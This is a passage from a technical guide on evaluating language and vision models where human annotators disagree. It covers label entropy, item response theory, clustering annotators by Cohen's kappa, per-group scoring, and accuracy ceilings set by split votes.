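They tested nine models of the time, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on each group. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the lowest group to about 0.5 in the highest, where most models scored below 0.6 on both sets of items.

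The "lowest fifth" covers a different range of entropy in each column. Because the SNLI and MNLI items came from the more disputed part of their datasets, their lowest fifth extends to items that split about 83–17, which would be in the fourth fifth in αNLI. Readers can compare such groups across datasets only if the evaluator publishes the cut points as well as the scores.

Splitting at quantiles also requires many votes per item. In the original SNLI data, 58% of pairs are unanimous, so a cut at the lowest third would separate items that all have zero entropy. In *HuCurl*, Elgaar and Amiri (2023) sorted items into easy, medium and hard by label entropy and found far more easy items than hard ones in most of their datasets. They made balanced versions by drawing equal numbers from each group, which has the same drawback as oversampling contested items.

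Nie and colleagues argue that a model can only guess at the majority opinion on the most divided items, and they question whether better scores there mean anything. Their own human comparison gives some reason to disagree, because even in this disputed material most items had a stable majority label that models often missed. They had a separate crowd label 200 items from each part, with a hundred labels per item. The new crowd's majority matched the first crowd's on 97% of αNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items, while the best models reached 85%, 79% and 64%. The two crowds presumably agreed less often on the most divided fifth of items, for which the team gives no separate figure.

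### Newer language models on ChaosNLI

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, split equally between low, medium and high entropy. On MNLI the models missed the majority label on 28–36% of items. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, missed 36% in the 2020 study, so several years of general progress brought only a modest gain on these items. However, Nie and colleagues had trained RoBERTa specifically for this task, whereas Kohli gave the general-purpose models only a short prompt.

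Kohli doesn't report accuracy for each third, but of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the high-entropy third, ten in the medium and five in the low. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the same "wrong" answer as the models, so many of the 51 items are poor evidence that the models failed.

Kohli also compared the distribution of the nine models' votes with that of the hundred human votes, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.19 in the low third, 0.26 in the medium third and 0.35 in the high third. Part of this rise would occur even with nine people in place of the models, because nine people drawn at random would differ from their own population by about 0.03 on a 98–2 item and about 0.14 on a 50–50 item. The models' distances are larger than sampling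 alone would explain, even in the low third.

Using a small number of human labels can also distort this kind of comparison. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) estimated how many independent human annotators would show as much variety in their errors as a panel of 32 language models. For SNLI, the estimate was about 6.5 people with all hundred labels as the reference, but about 4.4 with only five, although the models' answers were the same. Errors in the smaller reference made all the models appear to be wrong in the same direction, and so more alike than they were.

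### Item response theory

Label entropy takes no account of which answer is right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, starts from right and wrong answers and estimates each item's difficulty together with the ability of each person who took the test. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, used a common version of it:

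P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is a person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The parameter a controls how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability, and c is the chance of getting the item right by guessing. When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is halfway between c and 1. Lalor and colleagues describe b as the ability at which this chance is 50%, which is true only when c is 0. When c is 1/3, the chance is 67%.

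The researchers had about 1,000 people answer 180 SNLI pairs and another 1,000 judge 134 phrases from film reviews. One SNLI pair, "A little girl eating a sucker" and "A child eating candy", had a difficulty of −2.74. Another pair, with the gold label contradiction, had a difficulty of 0.51. Its first sentence describes people watching a tournament in a stadium, and its second describes people sitting outside on the grass. With a = 1 and c = 0, a person of average ability (θ = 0) would get the candy pair right 94% of the time and the stadium pair 38% of the time.

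Some stadiums do have grass seating, as Lalor and colleagues point out, so a person who gets the stadium pair wrong may have a good reason. The method counts every answer that differs from the gold label as an error, so a high b can mean that the item is hard, that its answer is disputable or that the gold label is wrong. If everyone gave the same answer and the gold label was different, label entropy would be zero and b would be very high.

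Lalor and colleagues then trained three small neural networks on different amounts of data, from 100 examples up to the full training sets. Items that were hard for people were also harder for the networks at every training size, and extra data helped more on the easy items. On film reviews, two of the networks became less likely to get the hardest phrases right as their training data grew. An overall score could have risen throughout despite this decline.

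The method needs people who each answer many items, and annotator identifiers to link their answers. Five votes per item are not enough for good estimates if each person labelled only a handful of items. An evaluator can instead use models as the test-takers, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* did to search for wrong answer keys, but b then measures difficulty for models.

### Images that are hard for people and images that are hard for machines

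In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and machines find the same items hard. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Three sets of human labels were 82–83% accurate, and thirteen image classifiers trained on similarly imperfect human labels were 84–90% accurate.

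The team first ranked the photographs by how confident a classifier was in its answer. Accuracy rose with confidence at a slope of 1.00 for classifiers but only 0.11 for people. At those slopes, going from photographs with 50% confidence to those with 90% would raise the classifiers' accuracy by about 40 points and people's by about four. Ranking photographs by how many of the other classifiers got them right gave nearly the same result, with slopes of 1.00 and 0.08. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on the photographs where the classifiers had low confidence.

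The result changed when the team ranked the photographs by human difficulty, using either average labelling time or the entropy of at least 47 human labels. Both people and classifiers then did clearly worse on the harder photographs. Photographs that were hard for people were generally hard for the classifiers too, but the classifiers also failed on many that people found easy. Splitting only by human disagreement would leave those classifier-specific failures scattered through the easy strata.

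The classifiers' slope is steep partly because the ranking comes from classifiers trained on the same photographs. Liu and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on different people's labels and with different architectures. The classifiers' errors were still more similar to one another's than to people's.

Labelling time is easy to record and can be used even when an item has only one label. It can also identify items that people eventually agree on but have to think about. It is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because long texts take longer to read and annotators take breaks. In ChaosNLI the mean time per item was 16–21 seconds and the median 10–13 seconds, and Nie and colleagues consider the median more reliable. An evaluator should probably compare times only among texts of similar length.

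### Entropy of model predictions

Items can also be sorted by the entropy of a model's predictions, which can be calculated without human labels. In *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?*, Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020) sorted 214,354 questions about images this way. They trained one model that saw only the image, one that saw only the question and one that saw both, and grouped the questions into ten clusters by the entropy of the three models' predictions. Nine models, most of which were not used in the sorting, scored around 80% or more on the easiest clusters and about 10% on the hardest.

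Ten people also answered each question. Across the easier clusters, their disagreement rises with model difficulty. Among the three hardest clusters, the entropy of the human answers is almost flat, at 1.37, 1.45 and 1.34 (in natural-log units), while model accuracy drops from about 25% in two of them to about 10% in the last, so human disagreement can't explain that drop. In the hardest cluster, all ten people gave the same answer to 789 of the 8,854 questions. One of these questions was "What is this item?", about a book with pictures of vehicles on its page. All ten people answered "book", but most of the models named an aircraft.

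Several recent papers similarly use language models to find items that would divide people. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has models from different companies label the same texts and uses the entropy of their votes to direct experts' attention. Nakamura and colleagues recommend something similar, because their 13 models disagreed most on texts that also divided human coders. But the link can be weak. In Kohli's data, the entropy of the nine models' votes correlated at only 0.30 with the entropy of the human votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) looked at the probabilities that single models gave each label. On BABE, a dataset of news sentences labelled for bias, human agreement rose with the model's certainty for Luna and Sonnet 5, but the pattern was weaker and uneven for Qwen3-32B.

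An evaluator should not use a model's own uncertainty to split the items on which that model is scored. The model's confident mistakes would all fall in the "easy" stratum, and poor calibration would look like a different problem. Using other models' predictions reduces these problems, although models tend to share errors, as the image study showed.

### Difficulty levels assigned by the test's authors

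Many tests come with difficulty levels, such as easy, medium and hard, that the authors assigned while writing the questions. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, assigned these levels to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Easy questions required finding one fact in a passage, medium ones required combining clauses or doing a calculation, and hard ones involved several regulations or complex arithmetic.

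Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard questions for only three of the twelve models. Average accuracy across all twelve was 80% at every difficulty level. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 79% on easy questions to 91% on hard ones.

| Model | Easy (160) | Medium (182) | Hard (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
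| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve models | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

One of the three declines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is also doubtful. Pall attributes it to the scoring, which compared the wording of each answer with a reference. Gemini scored 76% overall by this method and 95% when another language model judged its answers.

Pall argues that the average is flat because hard questions usually spell out all the steps in the text, while medium questions often depend on one subtle clause. Counting reasoning steps measures how long the work is but not how easy the question is to misread. With only 64 hard questions, the results for individual models are uncertain, but the lack of any overall decline across twelve models is hard to dismiss.

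The levels may still describe the questions accurately. An evaluator can use the "hard" stratum to test whether models can handle questions that involve several regulations, though "several regulations or complex arithmetic" would be a better name for it. To call it hard, the evaluator needs results showing that people or models do worse on it. Pall kept the labels after seeing the scores and reported the mismatch as a limitation.

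### Choosing a measure

People often disagree when a task is demanding, but disagreement and difficulty are different properties. Disagreement is how much people's answers differ from one another, whether or not there is a right answer. An item's difficulty depends on how often people or models miss the answer that someone has fixed as correct. Annotators disagree over whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech, even though the sentence is easy to read. Nearly everyone may get a graduate-level physics question wrong even though physicists agree on the answer.

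| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do worse where people disagree? | Label entropy | The same number of votes on every item, ideally dozens |
| Does it do worse where the gold label won narrowly? | Share of the top label | The same |
| Does it fail on items that people get wrong? | Item response theory, fitted to people's answers | A trustworthy answer key and people who each answered many items |
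| Does it fail on items that take people longer? | Median labelling time | Recorded times and items of similar length |
| Does it fail where other models fail? | Agreement or entropy of other models' predictions | Several models that are not under test |
| Can it handle a particular kind of question? | Levels assigned by the authors | A written definition of each level |

Splitting by two measures at once can be more informative than splitting by either alone. In Kohli's MNLI sample, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, but people mostly agreed on only five of these, as measured by the entropy of their labels. An evaluator can read five items in a few minutes, and each is likely to reflect either a mistake that the models share or an error in the answer key.

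## Grouping annotators and scoring a model against each group

Vote counts and label entropy treat annotators as interchangeable. Suppose five people split 3–2 on each of a hundred comments. The vote counts are the same whether the same two people dissent every time or the pair changes. If the same two always dissent, they see these comments differently from the other three, and a model that matches every gold label disagrees with them on all hundred. An evaluator who has annotator identifiers can check for this, group annotators who label alike, and score the model against each group's labels.

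### Clustering annotators by agreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* forms groups from nothing more than labels and identifiers, in five steps:

1. Put the labels in a table with one row per annotator and one column per item, leaving a cell blank where the annotator did not label the item.
2. For each pair of annotators, take the items that both labelled and calculate Cohen's kappa.
3. Turn kappa into a distance, 1 − κ, so that people who agree are close together.
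4. Use a clustering algorithm such as k-means to sort the annotators into a chosen number of groups.
5. Give each item one label per group, by majority vote among the members who labelled it.

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of shared items on which the two gave the same label. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would match by luck if each kept using the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. Correcting for luck matters most when one label is rare. If two annotators each flag a random 2% of tweets as racist, they agree on 96% of the tweets, but their kappa is 0. (Where annotators can give an item several labels at once, *Beyond Majority Voting* replaces kappa with the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose.)

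Suppose six annotators have labelled the same ten comments, with 1 for offensive and 0 for not offensive.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
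| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B agree on nine comments, so p_o is 0.9. A flags half the comments and B flags 40%, so by luck they would both say "offensive" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and both say "not offensive" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time. That makes p_e 0.5 and kappa 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, for a distance of 0.2. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Kappa | B | C | D | E | F |
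|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| C | | | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| D | | | | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| E | | | | | 0.80 |

With two groups, k-means starts from two centres, assigns each annotator to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until no annotator changes group. It needs coordinates rather than distances, so a common workaround is to use each annotator's row of distances as coordinates. Here it puts A, B, C and D in one group and E and F in the other.

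The majority in the larger group finds comments 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 offensive. E and F also find the first three offensive, but they choose 9 and 10 instead of 7 and 8, and they tie on comment 5. *Beyond Majority Voting* breaks such ties by adding another annotator, though an evaluator can also drop the comment. The majority of all six annotators matches the larger group's labels on every comment, so E and F's votes don't change any of the gold labels.

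### Scoring against each group's labels

Suppose model X flags comments 1, 2, 3 and 7, and model Y flags those plus 8, 9 and 10. The last two columns use the nine comments for which both groups have a label.

| Model | Gold labels, ten comments | Labels of A–D, nine comments | Labels of E and F, nine comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 89% | 67% |
| Y | 80% | 78% | 78% |

X scores higher on the gold labels, but Y works better for groups E and F, and equally well for both. This is because Y flags everything that either group objects to, which may not suit the people running the site.

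*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators to train better models, not to score a model against each group. It trains on each group's labels, combines the predictions by majority vote, and scores the result against the overall majority. It clusters annotators in only 15 of its 40 datasets. In the other 25, the same three to five people labelled every item, so the paper treats each person as a group. An evaluator could score a model against each person in those datasets.

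The models trained on group labels beat the ones trained on majority labels in most of the 15 datasets, but some of the gains look large partly because the majority-trained model was weak. On tweets in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-trained model had a macro-F1 of 26.5 out of 100, while the group-trained models reached 56 to 66. A program that always answered "neutral", the label of 66% of the tweets, would also score 26.5, so the majority-trained model had learned almost nothing. Even a sound gain on this test would only show that group labels help predict the overall majority, and the model could still predict a small group's labels poorly.

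The same paper's Nigerian Pidgin dataset shows how sparse group labels can be. Eleven people labelled tweets for sentiment, three to a tweet, and one of them labelled 46% of the tweets while another labelled 4%. Clustering produced three groups, which had labels for 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 of the roughly 11,200 training tweets. If an evaluator scored a model on the tweets each group had labelled, the scores would cover different tweets, and the smallest group's score would cover only a ninth of the training set. The evaluator should compare groups only on tweets that all of them labelled. Each group label also rests on fewer than two votes on average, so many of these majority labels are one person's opinion. A per-group test needs several votes from every group on every item, which is far more labelling than most test sets have.

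### Other ways to form groups

The oldest approach is to group annotators by who they are. An evaluator can fix such groups before looking at any labels, and readers can easily understand a group like "annotators over 30". Expertise is also a natural choice. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites a finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both have had training.

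Grouping annotators requires individual labels and information about the annotators' backgrounds, which are often unpublished. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality ratings. Only 24 include individual labels. The creators of 45 gave no information about their annotators' backgrounds, and the creators of only 11 mentioned gender. People who share a characteristic may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK* starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree about whether a text containing a slur is hate speech.

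Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the two most polarised groups of annotators. Their polarisation index is high when annotators agree within each group but not as a whole. They calculated it for every possible division into two groups and kept the division with the highest average. Five annotators can form two groups in 15 ways, but twenty can do so in 524,287, so the method suits small teams.

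The search always returns the best division it finds, even if that division is poor. On tweets about sexism, agreement was 0.58 among all the annotators, 0.64 in one group and 0.53 in the other, so one supposedly united group agreed less than the annotators as a whole. On tweets about racism, agreement was 0.22 and 0.25 in the two groups and 0.23 overall. Both groups agreed more than the whole only on a set of Italian tweets about LGBT people, at 0.40 and 0.39 against 0.35.

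In *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach*, Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh (2020) built a network of 4,053 crowd workers who had judged whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. They linked any two workers who had labelled the same comment, with stronger links between workers who agreed. They then used the Louvain method, an algorithm for finding communities in networks, to find groups of workers with strong links to one another. The method determines the number of groups automatically, but they kept only groups with at least 250 members so that they had enough labels to train on.

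Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, trained a neural network to predict how each annotator would label each sentence, then clustered the network's internal representations of these predictions. This can reveal similarities between people who never labelled the same sentence. But each clustered point represents one annotator's reaction to one sentence, so a person may fall into one cluster when judging a sentence about gender and another when judging one about coronavirus. To build an answer key for each group of people, an evaluator would first have to assign every annotator to a single cluster, such as the one containing most of their labels.

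In the best version, which used sentences from news articles, 7 of 19 clusters had a political make-up clearly different from that of the annotators as a whole. One cluster was 64% left-leaning, compared with 44% in the dataset. The network had no data on the annotators' politics, so this is some evidence that the clusters reflect opinions. Some other versions mostly grouped points by annotator identifier or by similar sentences, which Vitsakis and colleagues discovered only by reading the clusters.

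### Choosing the number of groups and checking that they hold

*Beyond Majority Voting* sets the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any item, which gave three groups in nearly every case and five in one. It prefers odd numbers because the final answer is later chosen by a vote over the groups' predictions. Both rules make sense for training, but neither depends on how many camps the annotators form.

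Vitsakis and colleagues instead chose the number with the highest silhouette score. If a is an annotator's average distance to the rest of the group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart. For annotator A in the example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.9, which gives a score of 0.78. The average over all six annotators is about 0.75. Vitsakis and colleagues take 0.5 as the threshold for moderately good clusters.

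Silhouette scores can't be calculated for a single group, so they can't show that the annotators form only one group. An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the labels on each item among the people who labelled it and clustering again. Shuffling leaves every vote count unchanged but removes any consistent difference between people. If the real groups are not clearly better separated than the shuffled ones, the evaluator has no good reason to split the annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) offers a more formal test of whether polarised labels can be traced to particular groups. It also finds that some polarisation can't be attributed to any group of annotators, known or unknown.

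Bad groups are commonly caused by pairs of annotators who labelled few of the same items. If two people agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, their kappa is 0.6. Its standard error is about 0.25 with ten shared items and about 0.08 with a hundred. The six annotators above are easy to group only because the example is tidy.

Kappa is undefined when two annotators have used only one label between them on their shared items, because p_e is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Many pairs of Wikipedia annotators had only one comment in common. If the two agreed on it, kappa was undefined and Wich and colleagues removed the link between them, but if they disagreed, kappa was 0 and the link stayed. Removing the links with undefined kappa eliminated more than half of the 1.56 million links, disproportionately those between annotators who had agreed.

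Wich and colleagues therefore also devised a rule that accounts for the number of shared comments. One agreement gives a weight of 0.6 and one disagreement 0.2, and the weight moves towards 1 or 0 as agreements or disagreements accumulate. A simpler option would be to ignore pairs with fewer than, say, 30 items in common. *Beyond Majority Voting* does not settle how to treat annotators who share no items.

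The groups should also stay stable when the items change. To check this, the evaluator can resample the comments with replacement, cluster the annotators again, repeat this a few hundred times, and count how often each pair of annotators ends up in the same group. An annotator who keeps switching groups is better left out of both. The comments used for scoring should be different from those used for clustering, because using the same labels twice can create a chance gap between the model's scores for the two groups.

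### Classifiers trained and tested on different groups

Wich and colleagues trained a classifier on each group's labels and another on all annotators' labels, then tested each one against every set of labels. The table shows macro-F1, out of 100, for the three large groups they found with their own rule for weighting links.

| Training labels | Tested on everybody's labels | Tested on group 1 | Tested on group 2 | Tested on group 3 |
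|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 88.6 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Group 1 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Group 2 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| Group 3 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

Scores vary by up to nine points along a row but by less than one point down a column, so a classifier's score depended far more on whose labels it was tested against than on whose labels it was trained on. The near-identical rows suggest that noisy labels, rather than neglect of groups 2 and 3, explain most of the lower scores on those groups. Everybody's label for a comment is the majority of about ten votes, while a group's label comes from only a few of those ten and is noisier. Noisy labels lower the score of any classifier, including one that shares the group's views perfectly.

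Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) avoided this problem in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, a study of the same Wikipedia comments. They used only comments that at least six people from each of two groups had labelled, and drew six labels per group. They compared men with women, native with non-native speakers of English, people under 30 with people over 30, and people with and without education beyond high school. For each group they trained 20 classifiers, drawing different annotators each time.

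| Labels used for testing | F1 of classifiers trained on this group | F1 of classifiers trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.814 | 0.768 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.861 |
| Men | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.855 |

On a test set with labels from both groups, classifiers trained on men's and women's labels did not differ significantly (p = 0.83), but those trained on labels from groups split by first language, age or education did (p ≤ 0.001 for each). Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that these three characteristics affect how people perceive attacks. They note that an earlier study did find a gender difference for offensive content, and think the task may explain the different result.

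The differences in the table may not reflect the groups' viewpoints. If each classifier had learned its group's own view, the middle column would be higher in every row. But classifiers trained on native speakers' labels matched non-native speakers better than those trained on non-native speakers' own labels, and classifiers trained on the labels of people with less education likewise did better at matching people with more. These classifiers also caught more attacks on every test set. The simplest explanation is that some groups' labels taught the classifier to flag more comments, which raised its score whichever group labelled the test set.

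### Averaging over annotators or pooling their labels

With enough labels per person, an evaluator can skip the groups and score the model against each annotator separately. The evaluator then needs to combine the scores. If the model's accuracy on annotator a is s_a, and that annotator labelled n_a test items, the two usual ways are

average = Σ s_a / N

pooled = Σ n_a s_a / Σ n_a

where N is the number of annotators. Suppose one annotator labelled 900 test items and the model matches 90% of those labels, while two others labelled 50 items each and the model matches 60%. The pooled score is 87% and the average is 70%. Pooling describes how the model does on a typical label and favours prolific annotators. Averaging describes how it does for a typical annotator.

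Real test sets can be nearly as lopsided. In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used a dataset in which five annotators judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. One annotator had 524 labels in the test set and another had 68. In a pooled score, the first would count for 34% and the second for 4%. Heinisch and colleagues averaged over annotators instead, so each counted for 20%.

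The choice between average and pooled F1 can change which model scores higher. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) compares a new model with an earlier one, AART. Both predict individual annotators' labels. On a dataset of tweets that 819 people rated for offensiveness, the new model had the higher average F1 (73.8 against 71.1), while AART had the higher pooled F1 (80.0 against 76.2).

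The average is the less reliable of the two results. Scores varied by two to three points between runs, and there were only about 2,800 test labels, or three or four per person. With four labels, a single answer can change an F1 score a lot. Averaging over people makes more sense when each person has at least a few dozen test labels. With fewer, an evaluator can average over groups instead.

### Annotators the model has already seen

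Researchers can split a dataset with several annotators into training and test data by item, which puts new comments in the test set but keeps the same annotators. They can also split it by annotator, so that the test set contains labels from new people, possibly on comments that are also in the training data.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried splitting by item and by annotator on five tasks, including judging how polite or offensive a text is. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary identifying number. When they split by item, adding demographics improved the predictions a little and adding the number improved them a lot. When they split by annotator, both gains almost vanished.

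An annotator's ID number could not help the model predict ratings by new people, but demographic facts could have helped if people with the same background rated alike. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these facts helped mainly with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set. The facts gave no consistent gain for people with a common combination, so the model had been using them to identify individuals.

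An evaluator should therefore report whether the test annotators also supplied training labels. Splitting by item is right for a tool that will serve people whose past ratings it has. Heinisch and colleagues rearranged their data for this purpose because two of the five annotators had originally appeared only in the test set. For a tool that will serve strangers, the evaluator should split by annotator and expect lower scores. The result is also a reason for caution about demographic groups, since a model's score against "women over 60" may be a poor guide to how it will do for another woman over 60.

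### Annotators who disagree with the others

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of annotators these models predict poorly. They ran 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 English datasets and calculated the error for each annotator. They then related the error to the annotator's disagreement (the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently) and sparsity (the share of texts the annotator had not rated). Their regression compared annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm, and controlled for the number of test ratings each annotator had.

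| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. For a model that answers yes or no to a yes-or-no question, this is the error rate, so a difference of 0.025 would mean 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels. The link with disagreement remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues resampled the data sources or left out any one family of algorithms.

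The sparsity result surprised the researchers, who had expected the algorithms to do worse on people who supplied less training data. The effect of sparsity is not statistically significant (p = 0.158), and the confidence interval rules out an effect more than about an eighth as large as that of disagreement. But every annotator had at least one rating in the training data, so the result doesn't extend to annotators with none. It is also a correlation, since nobody tested what happens when a person's ratings are removed, and people who rate a lot may differ from people who rate a little.

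Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want good model performance should work on guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise scores, but where annotators hold different views, they could do so by instructing the minority to answer like the majority.

### Carelessness, strictness or viewpoint

Annotators who click at random disagree with everyone and are impossible to predict, so careless annotators could produce part of the pattern that Lowmanstone and colleagues found. They could also form a cluster. A random clicker's kappa with any other annotator is about 0, so their distance to everyone is about 1. If k-means uses each annotator's row of distances as coordinates, the random clickers have nearly the same coordinates and end up in the same group, even though they don't agree with one another.

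Wich and colleagues weighted the links between Wikipedia annotators with an agreement measure similar to kappa and found four large groups. Agreement was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50 within three of them and 0.31 within the fourth, compared with 0.44 among all the annotators. The low agreement in the fourth group suggests that it is a collection of leftovers. The other three are hardly distinct, because agreement barely falls when any two of them are merged. A group with its own viewpoint should agree internally on new comments and agree less with outsiders.

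An evaluator can also look at each group's accuracy on check items with obvious answers, like those the *Agreeing to Disagree* team hid among the tweets, or have people label some items twice. These checks are safer than removing frequent dissenters in advance, because later clustering cannot recover a minority that has been removed. The builders of three datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed had removed dissenters this way.

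Strict annotators are harder to tell from people with a different viewpoint, because they too are consistent and agree with one another. The direction of the disagreements helps to distinguish them. Suppose two groups differ on 63 comments. If the first group flags 60 of them and the second flags the other 3, the groups probably rank the comments in much the same order but draw the line in different places. If the counts are 35 and 28, a difference in strictness cannot explain them. In the small example, E and F flag two comments that the others accept and accept two that the others flag, so they are no stricter. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2020), in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, propose using item response theory to detect biased annotators, as a complement to agreement scores.

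The two annotator groups for Akhtar and colleagues' Italian tweets seem to differ in strictness. The classifier trained on one group's labels found 47% of the homophobic tweets, and 30% of the tweets it flagged were homophobic according to the gold labels. The other group's classifier found 18%, and 53% of the tweets it flagged were homophobic, so the first classifier flagged more than four times as many tweets. Flagging a tweet whenever either classifier flagged it gave an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for a classifier trained on everybody's labels. That improvement may come more from flagging more tweets than from combining two perspectives.

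Strictness can be a sincere opinion, and a model should serve a group that wants more comments removed as well as it serves any other. But a gap in scores caused by strictness needs a different remedy from other gaps. If the model outputs a probability, the evaluator can choose a separate cut-off for each group on one half of the comments and score the model on the other half. If this closes the gap, the developers can serve both groups with the same model and an adjustable cut-off. If a gap remains and the group's members agree with each other, the model is probably missing something they see.

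## Telling a model's failure from an unreliable label

GPT-4o matched the majority label on 60% of the tweets where annotators split 3–2 over offensiveness. The model may be bad at hard tweets, or the labels may be unreliable. Another five people might well have voted the other way, and if the labels are that close to arbitrary, no model could have scored much higher. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so an evaluator first has to work out the highest score a model could get on these labels.

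### The ceiling set by disagreement

If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, the majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive only 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The three terms are the chances of three, four and five votes for "offensive". In the remaining 32% of cases, the gold label is "not offensive". A model that always predicts the view most people hold would therefore score about 68% on such comments.

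The ceiling is lower within the 3–2 tier, because the draws with four or five votes for the more popular view fall into other tiers. Three votes for "offensive" and two against occur 34.6% of the time, and the reverse 23.0% of the time, so the popular view wins 34.6 / 57.6 = 60% of the 3–2 votes. For any division of opinion, the ceiling on a 3–2 comment equals the share of people who hold the popular view.

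| How people in general divide | Majority of five finds the popular view | Ceiling if the vote was 3–2 | Score of one new annotator if the vote was 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 68% | 60% | 52% |
| 70–30 | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| 80–20 | 94% | 80% | 68% |
| 90–10 | 99% | 90% | 82% |

GPT-4o's 60% would be as high as any model could be expected to score if people divided 60–40 on every contested tweet, but it would be a poor score if they mostly divided 80–20 and the five annotators happened to split more evenly. For sentence pairs, ChaosNLI allows a direct estimate of that upper limit. Its hundred new votes per pair overturned 25% of the bare-majority labels in SNLI and 32% in MNLI, so a model that matched every new majority would score 75% on SNLI and 68% on MNLI against the old labels.

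### A human baseline on the same items

The cheapest check is to have new people label the contested items and score their labels as if a model had produced them. A new annotator will usually score below the ceiling, as the last column of the table shows, because they may hold the less popular view. In a 60–40 tier, a model that scores 58% would be six points above a typical person's 52% and two points below the 60% ceiling.

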